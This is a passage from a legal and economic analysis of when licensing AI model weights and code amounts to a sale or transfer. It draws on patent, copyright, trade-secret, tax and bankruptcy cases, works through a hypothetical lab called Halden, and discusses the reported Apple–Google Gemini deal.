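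The producer also relied on contract terms that reserved a right to sue internet pirates. The court gave them no effect because a right to sue is not one of the exclusive rights that the statute lets people own. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had applied the same principle a few years earlier in a case brought by a company called Righthaven. A newspaper publisher had assigned copyrights to Righthaven so that it could sue people who copied articles, but the publisher had kept the exclusive ability to exploit them. The appeals court held that Righthaven could not sue for infringement because it had received only a right to sue.

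Keeping the right to sue can therefore preserve a licensor's ownership under patent law but have no such effect under copyright law. If a lab grants a partner an exclusive license to its inference code but keeps the right to sue over copying, it may have transferred the copyright while still owning any patents that the code uses. This doesn't help the lab's counterparty argue that the lab transferred its weights, which probably have no copyright.

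Courts disagree about whether an exclusive licensee can transfer its license. In *Gardner v. Nike* (2002), Nike had given Sony a perpetual, worldwide, exclusive license to a cartoon character, MC Teach. Sony assigned its rights to Michael Gardner, and Nike objected. The current statute gives the owner of an exclusive right the "protection and remedies" of a copyright owner. The Ninth Circuit read this phrase to let Sony protect the right but not sell it. Under the 1909 statute, a licensee needed the owner's consent to transfer a license, and the court found no sign that Congress had changed that rule. It added that an owner has an interest in knowing who is using its work.

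A bankruptcy court in Delaware had reached the opposite conclusion the year before, in a case about the children's publisher Golden Books. It reasoned that the statute makes an exclusive license a transfer of ownership, and that owners can normally sell their property. This reading fits the statute's definition better, since Congress would have had little reason to call the licensee an owner if it wanted to withhold the power to sell. But *Gardner* binds the federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. A lab and its partner can avoid the dispute by stating in the contract whether the license is transferable.

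*Gardner* also shows how little copyright "ownership" may involve. Sony's exclusive license was by definition a transfer of copyright ownership, yet Sony could not sell its rights without Nike's consent. In a patent case, a veto like Nike's would be evidence against a transfer of ownership.

### The contrast with the United Kingdom

Under English law, a license ordinarily passes no interest in property and only makes lawful an act that would otherwise be unlawful, as a court said in *Thomas v Sorrell* (1673). The Court of Appeal applied this to an exclusive patent license in *Heap v Hartley* (1889), describing the license as permission to do something, combined with a promise not to give anyone else the same permission. The licensee had no property in the patent and could not sue in his own name.

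Parliament later gave exclusive licensees the right to sue infringers without making them owners. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an exclusive licensee can sue alongside the owner, as if the license had been an assignment. The Patents Act 1977 gives exclusive patent licensees a similar right. English courts therefore have much less need for anything like the substantial rights test. The 1988 Act also uses the strict definition of an exclusive license, so a sole license does not qualify.

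A veto over any "transfer of ownership" could produce different results under US and English law on the same facts. A US statute treats an exclusive license of a lab's code as a transfer of copyright ownership. Under English law, the veto holder would have to argue that the drafters used the phrase in an unusually wide sense.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law is the main protection for unreleased weights, and it distinguishes least between owners and licensees. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the "owner" of a secret sue. The text published by GovInfo defines the owner as whoever holds "rightful legal or equitable title to, or license in, the trade secret". The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, repeats this definition.

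In patent law, a non-exclusive licensee can never sue an infringer, even with the owner's help. A federal court in Delaware read the trade secret statute differently in May 2025. Yale University and the drug company Biohaven had accused two other companies of misappropriating trade secrets. The defendants argued that Biohaven had no right to sue because it held only a non-exclusive license, but Judge Christopher Burke rejected the argument, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Court Allows Biohaven and Yale’s Trade Secret Claims to Proceed*. His main reason was that Congress wrote "license" without restricting it in 2016, when non-exclusive licenses were already well known. This is one ruling by a magistrate judge at the start of a case, and the blog that reported his reasoning, *secrets secrets are sooooo fun* (2025), describes the question as still open.

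The federal act requires a plaintiff to own the trade secret, but most states also let someone who lawfully possesses it sue. Fenwick & West's *Can a Non-Owner of a Trade Secret Sue for Misappropriation?* describes a company that had designed a hydraulic system for a NASA rocket launch facility in Virginia. The company did not own the secrets in its engineering drawings, but the Third Circuit let it sue a competitor over them. Hrdy (2025), a trade secret scholar at Rutgers, points out that the ownership requirement is one of the few differences between the federal and state statutes, and advises companies to state in a license whether the licensee can sue.

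These rules make sense for deciding who can sue, because a thief who takes a secret from a licensee breaches that licensee's confidence and may ruin its business, whoever holds title. But they are useless for deciding whether the owner has disposed of anything. On Judge Burke's reading, a lab that gave its weights to five partners under ordinary non-exclusive licenses would have created five more "owners" and would remain an owner itself. A veto over transfers of ownership that used this definition would cover every license, however limited, under which a partner receives the secret.

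The lab's remaining title may also be fragile. *2nd Circ. Ruling Highlights Risks In Trade Secret Licenses* (McWhirter, Duffy and Beeber, 2022) explains that licensed information may remain a trade secret only if the licensee takes reasonable measures to protect it. In that case, the software company Turret Labs had let Lufthansa control who could use its program. Turret lost its suit because it could not show that Lufthansa or the other users had to keep the information confidential.

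### A know-how license that might have been an assignment

*Verson Corp. v. Verson Intern. Group PLC*, a 1995 case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, comes close to the problem of a license for secret technology that may breach a restriction on transfers. In the 1980s the predecessor of Verson, a maker of metal-forming presses, sold its international business to a group of managers and licensed its patents and know-how to their new company. After five years the new company could use the know-how anywhere, forever and without royalties, but the license gave it no right to assign the know-how.

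The managers' company then gave Enprotech, which competed with Verson in North America, a fifty-year exclusive right to use the know-how there to make replacement parts for Verson presses. Verson sued, arguing that this was an assignment. The managers' company replied that it was a sublicense, which its contract allowed.

The court followed *Waterman* and looked at the rights Enprotech had received rather than the labels, then at what the managers' company had kept. The company's exclusive right to repair the presses did not limit Enprotech's control of the parts market. The fifty-year term did not necessarily help the company either, because Verson alleged that the know-how would be obsolete long before then. The company's strongest point was that it could still make replacement parts when it sold new presses. If those sales made up a large enough share of the market, the deal might be only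 a sublicense. The court could not tell without evidence, so it refused to dismiss the case.

This reasoning suits model weights better than the patent cases do. The court judged the retained rights by their commercial importance and compared the length of the deal with the technology's useful life. A model may lose most of its commercial value within a few years, so a license's end date may matter less than it would for a patent.

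### Changing the terms of a weights license

Halden, the invented lab from earlier, has given a cloud company its weights and code under a perpetual exclusive license. To apply the factors to this deal, suppose the company can also sublicense the model on any terms, sell its license to anyone, and decide alone whether to sue people who steal or copy the model. Halden keeps title and can cancel the license only if the company fails to pay.

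A court applying the substantial rights test to this package would almost certainly find a transfer. Halden can't use, license or defend the model. Its right to cancel for non-payment is no stronger than Marowsky's right to recover his patent if Vaupel went bankrupt.

If the cloud company needed Halden's consent for each sublicense and the other terms stayed the same, *Vaupel* suggests that the deal would still be a transfer, since Marowsky had the same veto. The result would be less certain if Halden could also refuse to let the company sell its license. AMD had that power over Lone Star, but it also controlled whom Lone Star could sue, so the case does not show that a veto over resale alone would keep the deal from being a transfer.

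If the original terms also let Halden sue a thief or copier whenever the cloud company decides not to, Halden would have a right similar to the one that preserved the Mann Foundation's ownership. That right probably isn't enough here, because the company could give a royalty-free sublicense to anybody Halden sued. If the contract also required every sublicensee to pay Halden a royalty, Halden would have a real right to sue and would still be the owner under the patent test.

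Under the original terms, Halden has to stop running its own model. If it can keep running the model but can't license anyone else, the cloud company has a sole license. Disney's case suggests that this is still a transfer in US patent law, though under the reasoning in *Verson* it would matter how much of the market Halden could serve. In the United Kingdom, the code license would no longer be exclusive under the 1988 Act. If Halden can also license the model to the cloud company's competitors, the license becomes non-exclusive, so it fails the patent test and falls outside the US definition of a copyright transfer.

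In every version of the license, the cloud company has the weights, can run and retrain the model, and, on the reading in the Biohaven case, is an "owner" of the trade secret. A government that wanted to control who could operate the model would see little difference between the versions, yet a requirement that sublicensees pay royalties can determine which company owns the model.

### Tests designed for lawsuits

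That result points to a serious objection to using these tests on a disposal veto. Courts developed them mostly to decide who can sue. One aim was to protect defendants from several suits over the same patent, and in *Lone Star* the Federal Circuit also worried about owners selling "hunting licenses" to companies that exist to sue. Those aims make it natural to give the right to sue the most weight. The holder of a disposal veto has little reason to care about that right, except as a sign of who controls the asset.

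*Lone Star* shows how badly the test can fit a shareholder's consent right. AMD had signed away "all right, title and interest" in its patents, but the Federal Circuit held that it had not transferred all substantial rights. If AMD's charter had required a shareholder's consent to any sale or transfer of patents, AMD could hardly have claimed that the agreement was not a transfer. The Mann Foundation's license raises the opposite problem, because the foundation remained the owner but gave one manufacturer the exclusive right to exploit its patents worldwide until they expired. A shareholder whose veto was meant to preserve the value of those patents would have wanted it to cover that license.

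Under the patent test, a license also transfers ownership of either the whole patent or none of it, because the Federal Circuit said in *Mann* that a patent can't have multiple separate owners for the purpose of deciding who can sue. But a disposal can be partial. A lab that gives up the exclusive right to use its model in medicine has disposed of part of the asset, even if it clearly still owns the rest.

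The objection is weaker against the copyright rule. Congress included exclusive licenses in the general definition of a transfer of ownership, which applies beyond lawsuits and determines, for example, which deals require a signed document. A lab that granted an exclusive license of its code would therefore struggle to argue that it had transferred ownership only for litigation purposes.

Courts have also used the patent test for other purposes. In tax cases such as *Bell Intercontinental Corp. v. United States*, courts decide whether an owner has sold a patent by asking whether it has transferred all substantial rights. *Verson* concerned whether a company had broken a limit on assignments, which is close to the issue under a disposal veto. The court acknowledged that *Waterman* was about standing to sue and declined to apply its three categories rigidly, but it kept the principle that substance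 matters more than labels.

These cases are probably best used for their method of listing what each side receives and keeps. That method works for any kind of disposal, but how much each item counts has to depend on what the veto is for. Exclusivity, duration and the lab's remaining uses should count most if the veto protects value. If it protects control, the main questions are whether the partner receives the weights, whether it can modify them and pass them on, and whether the lab can make the partner stop using them.

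A court would still begin with the wording of Halden's special share, which covers only a decision to "sell or transfer" the weights. A judge may turn to the patent cases to interpret those words, whether or not those cases suit the clause's purpose. On the original terms, the government would have a strong argument under any version of the US test. If Halden had kept a real right to sue, the government would need the judge to follow *Verson* and give that right less weight. But *Verson* is a trial court's ruling on a motion to dismiss, and the judge wrote that the managers' company "may well prevail" once the court had all the evidence.

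## When a long or perpetual license counts as a sale

Contracts often grant a "perpetual, irrevocable and fully paid-up" license. Perpetual means the license has no end date, and irrevocable means the owner can't end it early at will. Fully paid-up means the licensee owes nothing more, whereas other licenses charge royalties for as long as the licensee uses the asset. These features are separate, so a perpetual license may still end if the licensee breaks its terms, and a six-year license may be irrevocable. Courts, tax authorities and accountants weigh the features differently, so the same model license may be a sale for some purposes and not for others.

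### Perpetual software licenses in Europe

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has gone furthest in treating a perpetual license as a sale. Its leading case, *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012), concerned database software that most of Oracle's customers downloaded from its website. Customers paid a fee for a non-exclusive, non-transferable right to use the software for an unlimited period. UsedSoft bought licenses that customers no longer needed and resold them, and Oracle sued it in Germany.

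In the EU, a copyright owner who has sold a copy of a program generally cannot stop the buyer from reselling it. Oracle argued that it had not sold any copies, because the download was free and the license left ownership with Oracle. The CJEU considered the download and the license together, because a download is pointless without permission to use it. Customers had paid a fee meant to reflect the economic value of the copy, and they could use it permanently. In announcing the judgment, the court said that an owner who makes such a deal "sells the copy to the customer". Otherwise, it reasoned, suppliers could avoid the resale rule just by calling their contracts licenses. Oracle therefore could not prevent resale, even though its license banned transfers.

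A customer that resold the software had to make its own copy unusable, and could not split a multi-user license and sell the unused places. Updates that Oracle had supplied under a maintenance contract became part of the copy, and the customer could keep using them after that contract ended.

The CJEU applied the same definition of a sale in *Software Incubator v Computer Associates* (2021). An agent that had promoted Computer Associates' data-center software in Britain and Ireland claimed compensation after the company ended their agreement. EU rules protect only agents who negotiate a "sale of goods", and Computer Associates said it had merely licensed its software. It kept title and forbade customers to modify, transfer or sublicense the program. A customer whose contract ended because of a serious breach or insolvency had to return or delete the program. The court held that supplying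 the software for a fee with a perpetual license could still be a sale, even if the license was revocable.

Both rulings concerned licenses without an end date, so they do not make a six-year license a sale. The court also read "sale" in light of the purpose of the rule that contained it. One rule protected the market in used software and the other protected agents, whereas a shareholder's veto protects the shareholder. The worry about labels still applies, because if the label were decisive, a lab could avoid a veto over sales by calling a deal a license.

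### Restrictions that keep a perpetual license a license

American courts have given more weight to the owner's restrictions. Timothy Vernor resold copies of Autodesk's AutoCAD design software on eBay. He had bought them from an Autodesk customer that had upgraded to a newer version for $495 a copy, when a new license cost $3,750, and had agreed to destroy the old copies. Autodesk repeatedly had eBay remove Vernor's listings, and he asked a federal court to declare his sales lawful.

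In *Vernor v. Autodesk, Inc.* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a software user is a licensee rather than an owner of the copy if the copyright owner calls the grant a license, significantly restricts transfers and imposes notable restrictions on use. Autodesk called its grant a license and barred customers from transferring the software without its consent, modifying it, or using it outside the Western Hemisphere. The trial court had sided with Vernor because customers could keep their copies indefinitely, but the Ninth Circuit said that neither permanent possession nor a single payment was enough to make the deal a sale.

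Computer Associates' license met the same three conditions, so the same contract could be a sale under EU law and a license in California. An owner can more easily satisfy the Ninth Circuit's test through drafting, since the owner writes the restrictions. US law is not uniform. In *Krause v. Titleserv* (2005), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that a company owned its copies of programs that a developer had written for it. The company had paid him substantial sums, he had agreed that it could use the programs "forever", and they had no written license.

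Halden, the invented lab, would have a weaker argument under *Vernor* than Autodesk did that it licensed its product rather than sold it. Halden's cloud partner can modify and sell the model, and faces few of the restrictions that made Autodesk's customers licensees.

### Selling a copy and selling the right to make copies

These software cases are about who owns a copy. After a customer bought its copy, Oracle still owned the copyright and could supply the same software to anyone else. A frontier lab's partner needs more than a copy, because it will run the model on many machines, adapt it and sell access. If a court applied *UsedSoft* to a delivery of weights, it would decide only that the partner owned its copy of the file. It would still have to decide whether the lab had sold the right to reproduce and exploit the model.

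US tax law separates these questions explicitly. The relevant regulation, section 1.861-18 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification of, and source of gross income from, digital content transactions*, applies to software and other copyrighted digital content for certain international tax purposes. It distinguishes a transfer of a copy from a transfer of copyright rights, such as the right to distribute copies to the public or to prepare new works based on the original. A transfer of a copy is a sale if the benefits and burdens of ownership pass to the customer, and otherwise a lease. A transfer of copyright rights is a sale if all substantial rights pass, and otherwise a license. The regulation includes worked examples:

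| Terms | Tax treatment |
|---|---|
| Perpetual license to use a boxed program, which the buyer may resell | Sale of a copy |
| One week's use, after which the customer returns the disk or an electronic lock disables the program | Lease of a copy |
| Exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt a program in one country for the rest of the copyright term | Sale of copyright rights |
| Non-exclusive right to copy and distribute a program for two years | License of copyright rights |

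In the regulation's example of exclusive rights, the licensee pays royalties for only three years because the program is expected to have no commercial value after that. The deal still counts as a sale, partly because the rights last for the full copyright term. The regulation therefore compares the length of a license with the legal life of the copyright, which can be 95 years for software that a company publishes. An exclusive six-year license would probably not be a sale under this approach, even if the program became worthless after three years.

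A deal can also be more than the sale of a copy if it includes the right to modify the program. When the IRS, the US tax agency, adopted the original rules in *Classification of Certain Transactions Involving Computer Programs* (1998), commentators wanted it to ignore a right to make derivative programs unless the licensee could also distribute them. The IRS refused. It decided that a substantial right to make derivative works is a copyright right on its own, while a right to make copies counts only if the licensee can distribute them to the public. It made this distinction because software is so easy to copy. A partner that could substantially rework a lab's inference code for internal use would therefore have more than a copy.

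Weights probably fall outside the regulation because they probably have no copyright. The definition of a computer program includes a database that is "incidental" to running it, but weights are usually the most valuable part of a model license. When the Treasury updated the rules in the Federal Register (2025), it declined to add uncopyrightable material such as consumer data and typefaces. Anyone who receives such material can copy, adapt and distribute it freely unless a contract or other restriction forbids it. Under the existing categories, most transfers of it would therefore count as sales or licenses of copyright rights, even if the recipient had no use for that freedom. A weights contract therefore needs to state the limits that copyright law would impose on software, including whether the partner can make further copies and pass them on.

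The Treasury also distinguished downloading a file, which gives the customer property, from using it on the provider's servers, which does not. By the same reasoning, selling access to a model through an API is a service, however long the contract lasts.

### Patents and know-how in tax law

Unreleased weights have more in common with secret know-how than with published software, and courts have often had to decide whether a know-how license was a sale for tax purposes. Many of these cases arose because the United States taxed gains from selling property more lightly than royalties, so owners argued that their licenses were sales and the government disagreed. In a dispute over a disposal veto, a lab would want to show that it had only granted a license. If its tax return had reported the deal as a sale, the veto holder could cite the return as evidence against it, though the return would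 not bind a court interpreting the veto.

The chemical company du Pont had developed a secret process for making sodium. In May 1950 it agreed to disclose the process to a British company for $225,000. The British company had to keep it secret for five years but could use it anywhere in the world. In *E. I. Du Pont De Nemours and Company v. United States* (U.S. Court of Claims, 1961), du Pont argued that it had made a sale because it had irretrievably given something up.

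The court disagreed because du Pont could still disclose the process to others. Seven months later, it granted similar rights to an American company for $400,000. Because a trade secret's value depends on secrecy, the court held that an owner sells the secret only if it also transfers the right to prevent further disclosure. Du Pont had received a single payment and could not make the British company forget the process, but neither fact made the deal a sale. Under this test, a lab could permanently deliver its weights to one company after another without selling them, so the test suits a tax on gains better than a veto meant to control who can run a model.

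The same court treated a ten-year agreement as a sale in *Hooker Chemicals & Plastics Corp. v. US* (1979). Hooker had given two European companies exclusive rights in parts of Europe and some overseas territories to its patents and know-how for rustproofing and treating metal. The rights also covered technology that Hooker developed during the ten years, once Hooker had held it for seven months. When the agreements ended, the companies kept everything they had received. Hooker reserved a right to sell its own American-made products in their territories, but the court found that it had no practical value because about 80% of the products were roughly 70% water, which made them expensive to ship.

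The end date in *Hooker* determined which technology the companies would receive, not how long they could use it. A model license can have the same structure. If the partner may keep every model it receives before the end date, the date only stops new deliveries. The license itself ends if the partner must delete its copies and stop using them. The contract should therefore say which applies, especially when it covers future models.

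Tax courts have given less weight to cancellation rights and the form of payment. In *Bell Intercontinental Corporation v. the United States* (1967), the U.S. Court of Claims said that a transfer can be a sale even if the recipient can end the agreement at will. According to the Tax Notes summary of the case, an owner's right to terminate does not prevent a sale either, and the method of payment is not decisive. Section 1235 of the tax code likewise treats an individual inventor's transfer of all substantial rights to a patent as a sale, even if the buyer pays royalties based on its sales. But the section's regulations exclude a transfer that ends before the patent expires.

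Even within tax law, the answer depends on which rule is being applied. Cohen (2021) objects to the IRS applying the all-substantial-rights standard to section 351, which can let owners transfer "property" to a company they control without paying tax immediately. In 1973, in a second du Pont case, the Court of Claims found that the concepts used in the capital gains rules were irrelevant to the aims of section 351. If Cohen is right, a limited license can be a transfer of property without being a sale. That would help the government in the Halden example, because its special share covers transfers as well as sales.

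### Why revenue accounting does not settle the question

A lab can record all the revenue from a license on the first day without having sold the model. The US revenue standard, Topic 606, treats software, drug formulas and finished films as functional intellectual property because customers can use them as delivered. A company normally books a fixed fee for such property all at once, when the customer has a copy and the license period has begun.

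The length of the license does not change this timing. Suppose a lab delivers a finished model under a two-year, non-exclusive license for $500 million. If the fee is fixed and the lab owes nothing further, it would normally book the full amount at the start, as it would for a perpetual license. The lab usually records royalties based on the partner's sales or use when those sales or uses occur. If the deal also includes unspecified future models, the lab would generally spread part of the fee over the period in which it must provide them.

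Early revenue is therefore some evidence that the partner received a usable model, but it does little to show whether the lab can license the model to others or will ever regain exclusive use of it.

### Irrevocability when the owner goes bankrupt

An owner's promise never to cancel a license is most vulnerable in bankruptcy. US law allows a bankrupt company's estate to reject a contract under which both sides still have substantial duties. In *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985), a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a license it had granted for a metal-coating process, and the licensee lost its right to use the technology. Congress changed the rule in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

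If the estate rejects a license covered by section 365(n), the licensee can either accept termination and claim damages or keep its rights for the rest of the contract and any extension it was entitled to choose. A licensee that keeps its rights must continue paying royalties without deducting its losses. It can enforce an exclusivity clause but cannot make the estate provide support or improvements. The section covers trade secrets as well as patents and copyrights, so it can protect a license of secret weights even if nobody holds a copyright in them.

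Section 365(n) protects only the rights that existed immediately before the bankruptcy case began. A partner entitled to all of a lab's future models could keep using those it already had, but probably could not demand models that the lab created afterward. Section 365(n) does not turn the license into a sale. The estate keeps title, the licensee's rights end at the time set in the contract, and the owner may still be able to cancel for breach if the contract allows it.

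A perpetual license that the licensee has already paid for may be protected from rejection in bankruptcy even without section 365(n). In *In re Exide Technologies* (2010), a bankrupt battery maker tried to reject an agreement that included a perpetual, exclusive and royalty-free trademark license. The Third Circuit held that it could not, because the licensee had substantially performed its side of a larger deal to buy a business.

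Bankruptcy courts also consider more than the label "license" when the licensee goes bankrupt. Vernor relied on *In re DAK Industries* (1995), in which the Ninth Circuit looked at the "economic realities" of Microsoft's software license to a computer seller and treated it as essentially a sale. In Vernor's case, the Ninth Circuit responded that *DAK* interpreted the Bankruptcy Code and did not govern the resale of copyrighted software.

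### Comparing the license with the life of a model

A simple calculation shows how much an end date matters when a model ages quickly. Suppose Halden grants a six-year license to a model whose remaining value halves each year, where remaining value means the worth of all its future use. After *t* years, the remaining share is 2^−*t*. A license lasting *T* years therefore covers this share of the model's value:

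1 − 2^−*T*

A six-year license covers 1 − 2^−6, or 98.4%, of the model's original value. Halden regains a model with only 1.6% of that value when the license ends, so the license is economically almost the same as a perpetual one.

Suppose the license also includes every model that Halden releases during the six years. If a model is released 18 months before the license ends, the license covers 1 − 2^−1.5, or 64.6%, of its value. The table shows how this share depends on the release date and on how fast models lose value.

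| Time from release to end of license | Value halves each year | Value halves every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| 3 years | 87.5% | 64.6% |
| 18 months | 64.6% | 40.5% |
| 1 year | 50.0% | 29.3% |
| 6 months | 29.3% | 15.9% |

Including future models also changes the total. If Halden released equally valuable models at a steady rate and each model's value halved every year, the license would cover about 76% of the combined value of all models released during the six years. If the starting value of new models doubled each year, the figure would fall to about 49%, because much of the value would be in models released near the end of the six years.

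The yearly halving is an assumption. Rapid progress in algorithms makes fast aging plausible, but a model's market value may fall more slowly than computing cost, for example if customers have built the model into their products. The percentages measure the share of a model's value that falls within the license period. Halden may lose less than that under a non-exclusive license, because it can still earn money from the same models during those years.

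A fixed end date therefore protects very little of the value of models that already exist at signing. It protects a substantial part of the value of models released shortly before the license ends, and all the value of models released afterward. A six-year license to one current model may leave the lab free to sell that model's successors to someone else. If the license also covers future models, the partner gets rights to six years of the lab's output, though the lab gets the newest models back with much of their value intact.

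If a veto is meant to protect value, whether the license covers future models therefore matters more than whether a license to one model lasts six years or forever. For a veto that protects control, the end date matters only if the partner must then stop using the weights and delete every copy, including versions it has modified. The partner may also have used the licensed models to train its own, which it can keep running after the license ends unless the contract restricts them too.

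## What the owner of a copyable asset gives up by licensing it

A lab that delivers its weights to a partner still has them afterward, because the partner receives a copy. An owner who disposes of a ship or a factory no longer has it. A lab accused of breaching a material asset clause could build a defense on this difference:

1. To dispose of an asset, its owner has to part with something.
2. A lab that gives a partner a copy of its weights still has the weights.
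3. The lab has therefore disposed of nothing.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and the second is true of the file. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because an owner can part with something other than the asset itself. A landowner who grants a neighbor a permanent right of way keeps all the land but can no longer fence off the path. The defense succeeds only if the lab still has everything it had before the deal, including the power to decide who else uses the model.

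In the 1961 du Pont case, the court held that the company had not sold its sodium process because it could still disclose the process to others. The lab might cite this holding, but it covers only whether du Pont made a sale. A disposal can involve giving up less than a sale does, and du Pont had given up its ability to keep the process from the British company.

The no-loss argument works for some licenses. If a lab lets a hospital send questions to a model on the lab's own servers, and the hospital would never have bought anything else from the lab, the lab gives up almost nothing. The argument fails when the partner competes with the lab or receives the weights.

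### Losing the power to exclude

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow explained that sharing information is riskier for its owner than selling an ordinary product, because a single buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost and so destroy the owner's monopoly. He thought legal protection could restore some of the monopoly but would never be more than a partial barrier. He also noted that owners might still want to share information, because other firms may be able to exploit it better than they can.

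A simple example illustrates how much the owner can lose. Suppose customers will pay a price of *P* = 100 − *Q* for access to a model, where *Q* is the total amount sold, and running the model costs nothing. If the lab is the only seller, its profit is *Q*(100 − *Q*), which is highest at 2,500, when *Q* is 50 and the price is 50.

Now suppose the lab gives a partner a copy, and the two sell the same service. Each chooses how much to sell, taking the other's output as given. If the partner sells *q*₂, the lab's best output is (100 − *q*₂)/2, and the same formula gives the partner's best response to the lab's output. Both firms are making their best choice only when each sells 33⅓ units. The price falls to 33⅓, and each firm earns about 1,111.

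The lab's profit has fallen by 1,389, or 56%, though it still has all its files. The percentage would be the same if both firms paid the same amount per unit to run the model, but it depends on how they compete. If they sold identical services and competed only on price, they would undercut each other until neither made a profit. The lab would lose nothing if the partner sold only to customers the lab could never have reached.

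By signing the license, the lab gave up its power to refuse the partner a copy. A lab could reply that competition caused its loss of 1,389, and that it would have lost the same amount if a rival had trained an equally good model. But nobody would call the rival's success a disposal by the lab, because the lab never had the power to prevent it.

The partner gains 1,111 from the license, which is 278 less than the lab loses, so no fixed fee would be acceptable to both. *On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) reaches a similar result in a more general model of two competing firms, where a firm will not license a major innovation to its competitor for a fixed fee, although equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones. Charging a royalty on each sale would not make the deal in the example worthwhile either, because this market can yield at most 2,500, however many firms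 share it.

The license therefore pays only if the partner brings something more, such as customers or computing power. Suppose the partner's customers raise demand to *P* = 110 − *Q*. Each firm then earns about 1,344 before any fee. The lab earns 1,156 less than it would by selling alone in the original market, so both firms gain from any fee between 1,156 and 1,344.

Computing power can make a bigger difference. Suppose demand returns to its original level, but the lab has only enough chips to sell 20 units. Alone, it charges 80 and earns 1,600. A partner with plenty of chips would sell another 40 units, lowering the price to 40. The lab would then earn 800 from its own sales and the partner 1,600, so any license fee between 800 and 1,600 would leave both better off.

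The lab may be right to sign such a deal, but it still gives up half the profit from its own sales. The deal is a disposal even if a good price makes it worthwhile, just as selling a building for more than it is worth is still a disposal.

### Why partners pay for exclusivity

Each new license also changes what the earlier ones are worth. Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *How to License Intangible Property*, studied a research lab that licenses an innovation to firms that compete with one another. They found that the firms' demands for licenses are interdependent, so the lab does not maximize its profit by simply setting a price and selling to every firm willing to pay it. The example shows why, using the original demand and no shortage of chips:

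| Firms selling the model | Profit of each firm | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 2,222 |
| 3 | 625 | 1,875 |
| 4 | 400 | 1,600 |

Suppose a partner has already paid 1,111 for a non-exclusive license. The lab could then license a second company, which would pay up to 625 to become the third seller. The lab would earn that fee plus 625 from its own sales, or 1,250 in total, compared with 1,111 if it stopped at one license. The first partner's profit would fall to 625, so it would lose 486 on the deal. A partner that foresees this will either pay much less or insist on a sole license.

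A strictly exclusive license is worth still more to the partner, who would pay up to 2,500 for it, because the lab has to stop selling too and the partner becomes the only seller. Kamien and Tauman (1986), in *Fees versus royalties and the private value of a patent*, found that an inventor trying to earn the most from licensing a cost-cutting invention to an industry licenses a single producer only if the invention is "drastic", which roughly means that firms without it cannot hold down its user's price. The model in the example is drastic in this sense because nobody can compete without it. A lab that made no sales of its own could charge one exclusive licensee 2,500 but could get at most 2,222 from two licensees together.

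Exclusivity is therefore a useful measure of how much earning power the lab has given up. After granting one non-exclusive license, the lab earns 1,111 from its own sales and can sell more licenses. Under a sole license, it still earns 1,111 but cannot sell any more licenses. Under a strictly exclusive license, it earns only what the partner pays.

The measure is rough because the scope of the license also matters. A non-exclusive license to a direct competitor can harm a lab far more than an exclusive license for a country where the lab has no customers.

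### Degrees of access to a model

For a veto meant to control who can run a model, every delivered copy matters, whether or not the license is exclusive. The amount of control that a partner gains depends on what it receives. Researchers have worked out scales of access for models that developers release to the public. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described a range that runs from fully closed systems to fully open ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes using a model through an app, sending it requests through an API, fine-tuning it through an API, downloading its weights, and downloading its weights, data and code. A private license can stop at similar points, and it can also keep the weights under the lab's control on someone else's machines:

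| What the partner gets | What the partner can do | What the lab can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers through an interface | Use the answers, and perhaps fine-tune the model through the lab's service | Monitor requests, limit them, change the model or cut off access |
| Weights hosted under the lab's control | Run the model close to its own data and products | Update the model or shut it down, as long as the security holds |
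| Delivered weights | Run, copy, study and retrain the model | Sue for breach and withhold later models |
| Delivered weights, training code and know-how | Build successors as well | Sue for breach and withhold later improvements |

The lab loses the most control when it delivers the weights. Solaiman notes that a developer can track what users do through an API and enforce limits on it, but that misuse of a downloaded model is difficult to track. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that a provider offering fine-tuning through an API can filter the training data for harmful material, but cannot restrict how people fine-tune a model they have downloaded. Even with a known partner under contract, the lab has to find out about a breach before it can act.

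A partner that also receives training code and know-how no longer depends on the lab for the next model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argues that the risks and benefits of opening up a model depend on which components and documents the developer makes available. The same applies to a license, so "access" in a contract means little without a list of what the lab will hand over.

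### Apple's rights to Google's Gemini

Apple's deal with Google shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell which degree of access a partner has. In a joint statement on January 12, 2026, the companies announced a multi-year collaboration under which Apple's next generation of AI models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). The models would help power Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, including a new version of Siri. They would run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling harder requests on servers without exposing users' data.

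The companies did not disclose the terms. Apple had been planning to pay about $1 billion a year, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026). According to 9to5Mac, the Financial Times reported that the deal was a cloud computing contract that could be worth several billion dollars over time. If so, the companies may not have called it a license. A veto that listed only "licenses" might not cover such a deal, even if Apple received the weights.

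The most important question for control is whether Apple received the weights. The Information reported in March, citing one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement, that Apple had "complete access to the Gemini model in its own data center facilities" and could use it to produce smaller models. According to *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an earlier press report had described a version of Gemini with 1.2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), which Google had modified to run on Apple's servers.

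Full access would help Apple distill Gemini into a smaller "student" model. Gemini's good answers and the reasoning behind them become training data for the student, as The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* describes. A company can do this through an interface that shows the model's reasoning. A company with the weights can also train the student to imitate the internal computations that produce the answers. This can work better than copying the answers alone, according to The Information's report as quoted in MacTech's *Apple can now distill Gemini to customize it for Siri* (2026).

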